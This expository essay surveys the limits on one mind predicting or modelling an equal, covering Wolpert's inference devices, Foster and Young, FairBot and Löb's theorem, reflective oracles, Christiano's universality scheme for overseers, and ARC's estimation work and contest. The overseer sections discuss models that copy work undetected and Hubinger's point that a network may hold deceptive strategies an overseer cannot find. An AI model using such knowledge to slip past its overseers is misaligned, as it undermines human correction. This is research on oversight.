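A defier that is told the prediction needs no intelligence to prove it wrong. Someone could wire a lamp to a keyboard so that it lights up when anyone types "off" and stays dark when anyone types "on", and every prediction typed on the keyboard would be wrong. Rummens and Cuypers argued in 2010 that this kind of failure is compatible with determinism. In a deterministic universe, an outside observer could in principle predict everything, because the prediction would have no effect on the universe. They call this external predictability.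 Embedded predictability, which requires a predictor inside the universe, can fail because the prediction is an event with effects. They note that Popper made a similar distinction in 1950.

A person in the room can still predict the lamp correctly by writing the prediction on paper and typing something else. Predicting an equal is harder because an equal may work out the prediction without being told it.

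### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert removes time and computing power from the problem. He starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering everything that ever happens in it. An inference device has two parts, X and Y, whose values depend on the history. X is the device's setup, which includes the question it has to answer and any program or data it receives. Y is its conclusion, +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and each answer must occur in at least one history. A computer, a telescope with an astronomer, or a filing cabinet with a clerk can count as a device.

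A device "weakly infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Does it have this value?" in every history containing that setup. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. It therefore needs one setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂, to answer "Is the other's answer yes?", and another that guarantees Y₁ = −Y₂, to answer "Is the other's answer no?"

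Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. He proves that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other.

The proof is by contradiction. If device 1 infers device 2, some setup x₁ guarantees Y₁ = Y₂. If device 2 infers device 1, some setup x₂ guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both x₁ and x₂. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible because Y₁ is +1 or −1.

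Wolpert illustrates this with a grid in which each square is a possible history and holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup is the row, and the yellow device's setup is the column. Each device's conclusion is the direction of the particle of its color. For the purple device to infer the yellow one, the two particles must agree in every square of one row and disagree in every square of another. The yellow device would need two such columns to infer the purple one. It can't have them, because every column crosses both rows and so contains both an agreement and a disagreement.

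The theorem holds for deterministic and random universes, and for computers more powerful than any that could exist. But it only rules out guarantees, so two devices can still predict each other almost perfectly. For example, suppose the particles agree throughout the first row and first column of a 100 by 100 grid and disagree everywhere else, and all squares are equally likely. In the first row, the purple device is always right about whether the yellow particle points up. In any other row, it is right about whether the yellow particle points down in 99 columns out of 100. The yellow device predicts the purple one equally well.

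It also matters that the two devices are distinguishable, meaning that they can be set up separately. Suppose one switch sets up two lamps so that they match when the switch is up and differ when it is down. If on means yes and off means no, each lamp correctly answers "Is the other lamp on?" when the switch is up and "Is the other lamp off?" when it is down. These lamps infer each other, but they are not distinguishable, because the same switch sets up both.

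Strong inference is a stricter standard, modelled on a universal computer. For every setup of device 2, device 1 must have setups that force device 2 into that setup and let device 1 correctly answer both questions about device 2's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates this result.

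For devices with finitely many setups, a counting argument proves this. Device 1 needs two setups for each setup of device 2, one for each question, so it has at least twice as many. If device 2 also strongly inferred device 1, it would need at least twice as many setups as device 1, which is impossible. This comes close to what Hayek wanted to prove, since the inferring device must be larger than the other, and size is counted the same way for both. But strong inference includes controlling the other device's setup, which is much more than most people mean by understanding someone.

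### Rational players who can't learn each other's odds

The failures so far have involved either a demand for certainty or someone who sets out to defy a prediction. Foster and Young (2001) make much weaker assumptions in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Their players only want to win, and a good forecast only has to be close to the true probability of each action.

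In the example, A and B play matching pennies every day. Each shows heads or tails. If the pennies match, B buys A an ice cream cone (for two heads) or a milkshake (for two tails). If they differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these.

Suppose first that the players think only about today. If A is certain to play heads and B predicts this, B will play tails. But if A predicts that, A will play tails instead. With any pair of definite choices, one player would want to switch, so if both predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random.

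A strictly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same. For example, if B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, B will choose at random only if B's enjoyment of chips and coke, and dislike of buying cones and milkshakes, make heads and tails worth exactly the same at that probability. B can base the forecast only on earlier beliefs and the pennies shown so far, so only finitely many forecasts are possible on any given day. Tastes can vary continuously, so the chance that they balance exactly at one of those forecasts is zero. At least one of the players is therefore making a bad forecast.

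The problem goes away when the prize is known to be one dollar. Each player can work out that the other should play heads half the time, and when both do so, each is indifferent between heads and tails.

Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might settle into some predictable pattern. Foster and Young prove that prediction still fails under these conditions:

- The game has two players and finitely many options, and one player's gain is the other's loss, apart from small random changes to each player's payoffs. Chance fixes these changes before play begins, and each player knows only their own.
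- In every equilibrium of the original game (a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone), both players use all their options with some probability. Rock-paper-scissors qualifies, as does matching pennies.
- The players are perfectly rational, value future rewards less than present ones, and learn about each other only from the actions they see.

If the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts goes to zero over time, which allows occasional bad forecasts. According to the published abstract, the forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. A manuscript version describes the failure as happening in almost every period, which is stronger than the theorem for patient players.

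The proof shows that two players who predicted each other well would both have to choose at random for many rounds in a row. If either became too predictable, the other would exploit that and expect to win more than is consistent with good forecasts. Choosing at random for that long would again require an exact balance, which has probability zero.

Kalai and Lehrer had earlier proved that rational players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is using. John Nachbar pointed out that this condition is hard to meet. If each player believes the other is tossing a coin with some fixed bias, each will calculate a best response and play it with certainty. Neither is then tossing a coin, so each player's beliefs rule out the other's actual strategy.

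Although the players have enough intelligence and memory to calculate anything, they fail to predict each other because their tastes are private and because strict rationality doesn't let them ignore even the smallest difference in value. The theorem doesn't cover a player who could read the other's preferences directly, or who was willing to choose at random when two options were nearly equal. An outsider may also find the players easy to describe. For example, if each player always responds to the other's past frequencies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails in games like matching pennies approach the equilibrium, even though the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

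### Stronger players and larger worlds

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge saw a similar limit in trying to write characters far more intelligent than their author. In chess, for example, a weaker player can't predict every move of a stronger one, because anyone who could would play just as well by making the predicted move in each position.

A player could predict an equal's moves without contradicting the argument, since copying those moves would leave the player exactly as good as before. A problem arises only if the player can predict a move in less time than the equal needs to choose it. The player could then use the remaining time to look for a better move, and might no longer be an equal. The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of prediction. A beginner who can't guess any of a grandmaster's moves can still be confident that the grandmaster will win.

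Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about can't hold a fully detailed model of that world, because the agent is smaller than the world. Even a world containing only the agent and one equal would be twice the agent's size. Traditional theories of rational choice instead treat the agent as if it were playing a video game from outside, with enough memory to represent every way the game could go. A real agent has to use hypotheses that leave things out, so the complete truth may not be among them, and Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee requires the opponent's true strategy to be among the possibilities. This argument rules out a fully detailed model, but not a smaller one that answers the questions the agent cares about.

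The arguments therefore exclude different things, and each depends on its own conditions:

| Argument | What it excludes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek's count of classes | Neither perfect prediction nor complete storage | None, because the two counts measure different things |
| Count of memory | Complete storage of an equal's current state, with room to use it | The state is as large as the memory and can't be compressed |
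| Scriven's defier, with time limits | Perfect prediction | The equal can find out or work out the prediction in time, or the predictor can't finish |
| Wolpert's theorem on weak inference | Guaranteed prediction in both directions | The devices can be set up independently |
| Foster and Young's theorem | Forecasts by both players that become accurate over time | Payoffs are private, and players see only each other's actions |
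| Vinge's observation | Perfect prediction of a stronger player | The predictor could use the predictions in its own play |
| Demski and Garrabrant's account | Complete storage of the world | The agent is part of the world |

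## The case that a mind can model its equal well enough

People who think a mind can model its equal rarely dispute the theorems against it. They drop a requirement in those theorems, such as speed or certainty, and build a model that works without it.

### A program that contains itself

A complete self-description doesn't need Hayek's endless series of pictures. This program, in the language Python, prints its own full text and nothing else:

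```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it, marked %r. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign.) Programmers call such a program a quine. It avoids the regress because the template has a gap where a copy of itself would go, and the program fills the gap only when it prints the full text.

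A program can also use its text instead of printing it. This one counts its own characters and correctly prints 50:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved that the trick works for any task that is a computation on a program's text and an input x. This result, the recursion theorem, means that each such task has a program, here called Mirror, that does the task on its own text and whatever x it receives.

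1. For any program q that takes two inputs, let fix(q) be the text of q with q's own text already filled in as the first input.
2. Let Builder be a program that takes q and x, writes out fix(q), and then does the task on fix(q) and x.
3. Let Mirror be fix(Builder). Running Mirror on x means running Builder on Builder's text and x. Builder then writes out fix(Builder), which is Mirror's own text, and does the task on it.

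Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that the same technique gives two programs access to each other's text. A full description of a program's code therefore need not be larger than the program that holds it. The earlier memory count still applies to an equal's current state, which can fill its whole memory, but its code is often much smaller.

Having a program's text does not guarantee knowing what the program will do. If Mirror must run its own text on x and output the opposite answer, it runs a copy of itself, which runs another copy, and so on without end, so Mirror never outputs an answer.

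Kleene's theorem also helps to defeat predictors, because a program can apply a predictor to its own text and then do the opposite, much as Contrary did. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs "yes". The same is true of any other question purely about behaviour, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

### Following an equal, late

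A mind that holds its equal's code can always run it. The computation this takes depends on how efficiently one machine can imitate another of a different design. *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (Hennie and Stearns, 1966) describes how a Turing machine with two tapes can imitate n steps of one with any number of tapes in about n log n steps.

Hennie and Stearns's simulator keeps all the other machine's tapes side by side on one of its own, with the symbols the other machine is reading lined up in a single column. When the other machine moves along a tape, the simulator has to slide that tape's contents until the next symbol reaches the column. To avoid sliding everything at every step, which could take n² steps in total, they divided the tape on each side of that column into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 squares and so on, with spare room in each, so that most moves shift symbols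 only in the nearest areas.

A rearrangement that reaches the ith area takes work proportional to 2^i, but it happens at most once in every 2^i/4 steps. So over n steps, rearrangements of each size add up to about the same amount of work, proportional to n, and there are only about log₂ n sizes. A million steps involve about 20 sizes, and a trillion steps about 40.

Imitating another mind is slower than being it, so the prediction comes late. If the imitation runs twenty times slower and the other mind takes an hour to decide, the imitator learns the decision after 20 hours. Two copies of one program on identical computers avoid the slowdown, but the prediction arrives at the same moment as the decision.

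A simulation can be useful even if it finishes after the decision it models. An auditor with the same computing power as a bank's system could rerun last week's decision, or check what the system would have decided had one detail been different. An imitator can also predict its equal's decision if the equal stops early. If imitation takes twenty times as long as the original computation, the imitator can predict a three-minute decision within an hour.

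Simulation fails when two minds each try to simulate the other before acting, because each simulation then contains a simulation of the other. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who held that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly if it knows their design, but can't do so while also taking part in the game.

### Proving instead of running

Programs that lack the compute to run each other may still be able to prove things about each other. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so game theorists usually expect both to defect.

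In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself does well against them, but adding one comment to a copy's code makes the two defect against each other, because each program only compares the text of the code and doesn't model how its opponent will behave.

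Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, analysed a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches all proofs of fewer than k characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate, provided k is large enough. This is surprising because each program is searching for a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both searches should run out and both programs should defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and every one of them either predicted defection or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

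The reason is a theorem of mathematical logic named after Martin Löb. Let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". Anyone who reads the code can prove that if F has a short enough proof, then F is true, because finding such a proof is exactly what makes FairBot cooperate. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if F has a proof, then F is true" can prove F itself. Leaving the length of proofs aside for a moment, the argument goes like this:

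1. Write a sentence L that says "if L has a proof, then F is true". A sentence can refer to itself in this way by the same trick as a quine.
2. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical job, so the system can also prove that L has a proof.
3. A proof of L and a proof that L has a proof together give a proof of F.
4. If F has a proof, then F is true. So if L has a proof, F is true.
5. That is just what L says, so the argument up to here is a proof of L.
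6. L therefore has a proof, and by step 4, F is true.

The FairBots avoid a regress because each one checks a long list of texts instead of running the other or waiting for it. One of those texts is a finite proof that they both cooperate. The self-reference is contained in the single sentence L, whereas if each program simulated the other, the simulations would be nested endlessly.

A real program can only search proofs up to some length, and Critch's main result is a version of Löb's theorem that allows for this. The proof has to include the limit k, but writing k takes only about log k characters. For example, a limit of 10^100 characters takes 333 binary digits to write. Step 2 makes the proof longer because the system has to describe one of its own proofs, but Critch expects a well-designed system to need only a constant factor more characters for that. The length of the proof therefore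 grows much more slowly than k, and the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

The two programs can be different, and can even be written in different programming languages. Critch proved that any two programs cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, as long as their limits on proof length are high enough and each allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. No one can exploit FairBot if its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too.

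One FairBot cannot gain by switching to "defect" once the other is committed to cooperating. A program that did this would have different code, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates.

Löb's theorem also makes it harder for a mind to rely on its equal's reasoning. If a system could prove "if '2 + 2 = 5' has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5", it could prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A sound system therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics that avoid this problem, but leaves open whether programs that reason in them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

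Searching for a proof takes even more computation. Critch limits how long a proof may be but doesn't count the time it takes to find one. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10^170 texts of just 100 characters, so trying them all is impractical. A practical FairBot would need a clever way to search, or someone to give it the proof.

A program that relies on proof also can't predict some opponents. Suppose FairBot meets a program with a much higher limit. This opponent looks for a proof that FairBot cooperates, defects if it finds one, and cooperates if it doesn't. If FairBot had a proof that the opponent cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and the opponent could prove that and defect, making FairBot's proof wrong. A sound system has no such proof, so FairBot finds none and defects. The opponent finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, so it cooperates, and neither program has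 made any prediction about the other, true or false.

### Answering at random when no fixed answer is consistent

Scriven's defier wins by making every definite prediction false. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by predicting probabilities, using an imaginary device that they call a reflective oracle. (An oracle, in computer science, is something that a program can consult for answers that it may have no way of computing.)

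The oracle receives a program and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

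- If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes. Then q would be 1 and the program would never output 1.
- If 1 − q were below one half, the oracle would always answer no. Then q would be 0 and the program would always output 1.
- If 1 − q is exactly one half, the oracle is free to answer yes half the time, which makes q one half, as required.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can do this for all such programs that are certain to stop and output 0 or 1.

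Two players can use the oracle to model each other. In matching pennies, A wins if the two pennies match and B wins if they differ. Suppose B shows heads with probability h. A asks the oracle whether h is above one half and, if it is, always shows heads. B, consulting the same oracle about A, would then always show tails, which would make h zero and contradict the assumption that it was above one half. Starting with h below one half leads to a similar contradiction, so h must be exactly one half, and the same is true of A's probability of showing heads. Each player therefore knows the other's odds exactly but cannot predict which side the other will show in a given game.

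Players who choose their actions this way always play an equilibrium of the game, and every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Foster and Young's players, by contrast, had no device to set their odds so precisely.

The players can also start out ignorant of each other. To meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition for learning, they need a set of possible strategies broad enough to include the best responses of players who expect their opponents' strategies to come from that same set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built such a set with reflective oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Leike concluded in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an agent's hypotheses can include worlds containing other agents of equal power.

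No program can be an exact reflective oracle. If one were, a second program could estimate to within 0.1 the probability that the oracle answers yes to a question, by going through enough of the oracle's possible coin tosses. The second program could do this for the question of whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the estimate was at least one half and 1 if it was lower. Because the second program uses no randomness, the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and either answer would be wrong. A true reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because programs can query it but can't calculate the probabilities of its answers.

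Less exact or less general versions are achievable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes strategies that a program can compute "in the limit", meaning it keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, though it may never be able to verify that it has. Some of these strategies come close to an equilibrium even when the players don't know what game they are playing.

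For a finite list of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues reduce finding an oracle to finding an equilibrium of an ordinary game, which existing algorithms can do. The programs on the list may consult the oracle only about questions on the list, and only a limited number of times. Ten questions with at most three consultations each give a game with 70 players.

The construction proves that equals can model each other's odds correctly without contradiction. It is weaker evidence that real minds could do so, because both players depend on a device more powerful than any program, and they have to consult the same one.

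### Knowing what another mind has learned

An overseer may not care how likely each of a model's actions is. Suppose a company trains a model to write original stories, and the model copies one from an obscure book. An overseer who hasn't read the book might praise the story, even if they are cleverer than the model in every other way. The overseer needs to know whatever the model knows that bears on the question.

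Christiano's name for this is universality. The overseer would be a large structure made of small steps. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model on hard problems by combining answers to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version of the scheme:

1. A person answers a question with the help of a model, which can take on parts of it.
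2. Training teaches the model to imitate the answers that the person gives with this help.
3. The person now works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

If the first model imitates a person working alone, and the person asks the model three subquestions each time, after one round the model imitates a person with three helpers. After ten rounds it imitates a tree of 88,573 people, although no step takes more than one person and three calls to a model. This assumes perfect imitation, and in practice errors could build up from round to round. Christiano calls the ideal end point of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

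In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define when such an overseer knows everything that some computation C knows. The overseer's beliefs are the answers it gives to questions. C may not answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of inferring beliefs from what C does. For example, if a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number hadn't been prime, one could infer that the program knows the number is prime.

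The overseer A dominates C, from an observer's point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ].

Here E is what the observer expects and E_A is what the overseer expects. Suppose the observer learns that the overseer gives a 90% chance that the story is a copy, while the model's beliefs imply 20%. The observer should then settle on 90%, because the overseer has already accounted for anything useful in the model's beliefs. The scheme is universal if, for every computation C, there is an overseer A[C] that dominates C.

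No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, so A[C] has to grow with C. Christiano wants it to be only slightly more powerful than C, just as a universal machine can run any other machine with a modest slowdown. One target is for a tree with a budget of kn to dominate any tree with a budget of n, for some constant k above 1. The overseer would then be somewhat stronger than the mind it understands, so this isn't quite modelling an equal.

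The hard cases are computations that searched for a rule to fit past data and now apply it to new questions. If the rule consists of axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", the overseer can check that they explain the data and then follow the same deductions. If the rule simulates a room atom by atom, the overseer also has to work out which atoms make up Bob. Christiano hopes that working this out isn't much harder than finding the simulation was.

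The worst case is a rule that works but that no one can explain. In Christiano's example, the rule makes forecasts by filling in a large table of numbers so that they satisfy a set of constraints and maximise a formula. There is an argument for why this should work, but it could be much harder to find than the rule, and a version that people could follow might be much longer than the rule. Christiano therefore wants the overseer to learn to trust such a rule from its track record, and to work out what the numbers refer to by looking for the simplest account of why the constraints hold.

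Christiano acknowledges gaps in the definition. Nobody has specified which ways of inferring beliefs are reasonable. Domination also depends on the observer, since an overseer that lacks any fact the observer knows can't dominate from that observer's point of view. Evan Hubinger argues in *Nuances with ascription universality* that a network might contain the results of a search for ways to deceive people without doing any searching itself, much as a table of answers contains no reasoning. The finished network may then have no deceptive belief for the overseer to match, so the overseer has to dominate the whole training process.

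The scheme might also fail outright. Christiano doesn't expect it to be universal if the people in the tree can receive any input, because some inputs would make them behave badly. Restricting the inputs would protect them, but it would also exclude knowledge they can only express in response to longer or stranger questions. The idealised versions assume perfect optimisation, such as a debate in which both sides always find the best argument, and that would take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano also thinks amplification alone is unlikely to be enough, because some of what a model has learned would never come up in the tree.

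The computation needed to run the overseer is less of a worry. An overseer that takes ten times as much computation as the model, but checks only one answer in a hundred, adds 10% to the total. But this only helps if someone has a universal overseer, and nobody has proved that any of these schemes would produce one. In experiments reported in 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained models to solve algorithmic problems. The results are some evidence that the recursion works, but very little evidence that it can uncover what another model has learned.

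### Choosing what to predict

FairBot has to predict only whether its opponent will cooperate, a player with a reflective oracle needs only the probabilities of its opponent's actions, and a universal overseer needs only the knowledge relevant to its question. None of them has to predict everything an equal will do, which is the stronger aim that the impossibility arguments address. As in coarse-graining, the modeller decides in advance which details to ignore.

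Some properties stay predictable however powerful the other mind is. Suppose the last step of a trading program replaces any bid above $100 with a bid of exactly $100. Anyone who reads that step can be sure the program will never bid more than $100, even if nobody could follow the earlier calculation or repeat it in time.

The choice of property matters because an opponent can defy a prediction about anything its code leaves open. If someone predicts that the next bid will be an even number of dollars, a program that works out the prediction in time can bid $99. But it can't exceed its cap, because no earlier step in its code can get around it. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether a program has such a cap, but two programs meant to trust each other can each include one where the other is sure to find it.

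## Does reading the weights beat running the network? Measurements on random networks

The theorems and conjectures so far leave open whether a network's average behaviour can be computed from its weights with less computation than sampling takes. ARC's matching sampling principle predicts that using the weights can at least match sampling. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on untrained MLPs with random weights.

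In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks with n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers between them, each with n neurons and followed by a ReLU. Each weight is drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n, then stays fixed. The inputs are drawn from the standard bell curve. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all such inputs for those particular weights. Averaging over all random networks would not help, because that average is zero for every output.

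Errors below are squared errors. Sampling with N runs has an expected error of 1/N times the variance of the outputs across inputs.

### Tracking averages instead of inputs

ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts from a description of the random inputs and works out how each layer changes that description, without running any input through the network.

The small network that computes the absolute value of x, where the shortcut for averages failed earlier, is a good first example. Its two middle neurons receive x and −x. If x follows the standard bell curve, so does −x. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The network adds the two outputs, so its average is 2/√(2π), or about 0.80, which is the exact average of |x|.

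In general, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average after ReLU is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of it. With one hidden layer this is exact. With two it usually isn't, because the second layer's inputs no longer follow a bell curve. Suppose the small network passed |x| through another ReLU. Nothing would change, since |x| is never negative. But a bell curve with the same mean and variance as |x| is negative about 9% of the time, so the formula would give an average of 0.82 instead of 0.80.

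Cumulants are numbers that describe such departures from a bell curve. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. (Two neurons have a positive covariance if they tend to be above their averages together.) A third-order cumulant involves three neurons:

κ(i, j, k) = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ)(Xₖ − μₖ)].

If i, j and k are all the same neuron, the third-order cumulant measures how lopsided that neuron's values are, and the values of |x| are very lopsided. For a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to any number of variables, every cumulant from the third order up is zero. Keeping the cumulants up to order K therefore approximates the distribution as a Gaussian plus its first few corrections.

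The method works like this:

1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and no other cumulants.
2. Multiply by the layer's weight matrix W. The averages μ become Wμ, the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and the third-order cumulants get multiplied by W three times, once for each neuron in the trio. If the cumulants going in are right, so are the ones coming out.
3. Estimate what ReLU does to the cumulants, keeping only those up to order K.
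4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, multiply by the last matrix, and output the averages.

Step 3 uses a Hermite expansion, which writes ReLU as a constant plus a straight line plus a parabola and so on, fitted to the range where the neuron's input usually falls. For the covariance of two different neurons, the first term of the series is the covariance of their inputs times both neurons' probabilities of being on. For example, if the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, each neuron is on half the time, so the estimate is 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The right answer is 0.0258. Covariances between different neurons are typically around 1/√n, so the terms the method drops matter less as networks get wider.

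The same shortcut doesn't work for a single neuron's variance, because a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself. The shortcut would give 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25, but the right answer is 0.34. ARC therefore calculates these variances directly from the bell curve, and does something similar at higher orders. When Wu and colleagues removed this and a related correction, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

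### What each order costs

At order 1, the method tracks one average per neuron and a single number for the typical variance. This takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it would with n runs.

Order 2 adds a table of n² covariances. Multiplying it by W on both sides takes about 4n³ FLOPs per layer, while a forward pass takes 2n², so order 2 costs as much as about 2n runs. Its squared error shrinks as 1/n², which sampling would need on the order of n² runs to match. (The constants in these comparisons depend on the depth.)

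At width 256, the table of third-order cumulants has 17 million entries and the fourth-order table has 4.3 billion. From order 3 up, ARC stores each table as a sum of products of smaller tables instead of writing it out in full, which saves a factor of about n.

With this saving, Wu and colleagues proved that the method can reach a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling needs 1/ε² runs, which take time proportional to n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows with the width. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a target ε² of about 1/n² or smaller, and a polynomial non-linear function, although Wu and colleagues believe that with more work they could extend it to ReLU. The theorem doesn't give the width at which the method becomes faster than sampling.

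ARC had hoped for a much more general result, that analysis can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, though it does not refute the matching sampling principle.

### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues then tried the method on ReLU networks up to 256 wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and compared its estimates with averages over 17 billion runs. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same number of FLOPs. With four hidden layers, the advantage was usually between 10 and 100 times, and sometimes the method matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The method also did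 poorly on narrow networks, where using a higher order sometimes made the estimate worse.

The error seems to depend mainly on the ratio of depth L to width n. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, divided by the variance of the outputs, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly follow this. Increasing the order K therefore helps a lot when the network is much wider than it is deep, and much less otherwise. The error from sampling, measured the same way, doesn't depend on depth.

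The method often does worse than sampling when compared by running time. ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware, and small operations that hardly add to the FLOP count take up most of the time. Wu and colleagues expect that better software would fix this.

The method could be most useful to ARC for estimating the probability of rare outputs. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of a rare event. They gave the third-order method about as many FLOPs as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The third-order method was still within 30% for events about a hundred times rarer, or roughly one in 570,000. It was more accurate than all the other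 methods tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

### A contest on the same problem

The White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, opened in May 2026 and poses almost the same problem. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC admitted that its methods break down as networks get deeper and said it was very confident that others could improve them. It also strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely, but the rules allowed any method, including sampling.

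Contestants submit a program that takes a network's weights and estimates each neuron's average value. Only the estimates for the last layer count towards the ranking. AIcrowd counts the program's FLOPs, so faster hardware is no advantage, and replaces the estimates with zeros if the program goes over its budget. A program's score is its squared error times the fraction of the budget it used, and lower is better. The fraction has a minimum (one tenth in Phase 2), which stops a crude estimate from winning just because it uses very little compute.

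The contest had a warm-up round on 8-layer networks, then two main phases, which AIcrowd described in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Budget per network | 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs | 2.2 × 10¹² FLOPs |
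| Ordinary runs the budget pays for | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Prize money | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The prizes for the best scores depend only on a private re-run with newly generated networks, as AIcrowd explained in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also awards $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, at its discretion, for the method it thinks most improves understanding of the problem, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. The winners were due on 15 November. The results below are provisional because they come from the public leaderboard and participants' own write-ups.

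### Thirty-two layers

ARC's expectation didn't hold in Phase 1. AIcrowd reports that the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, and participants' published write-ups support this.

Plain sampling scored about 647 billionths. More runs don't improve this score, because halving the error takes twice as much of the budget. The better sampling methods used carefully chosen inputs. In these networks, doubling an input doubles every output, so the effect of an input's length is easy to calculate exactly, and only its direction has to be sampled. Random directions bunch together by chance, which wastes runs. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions and scored 155 billionths.

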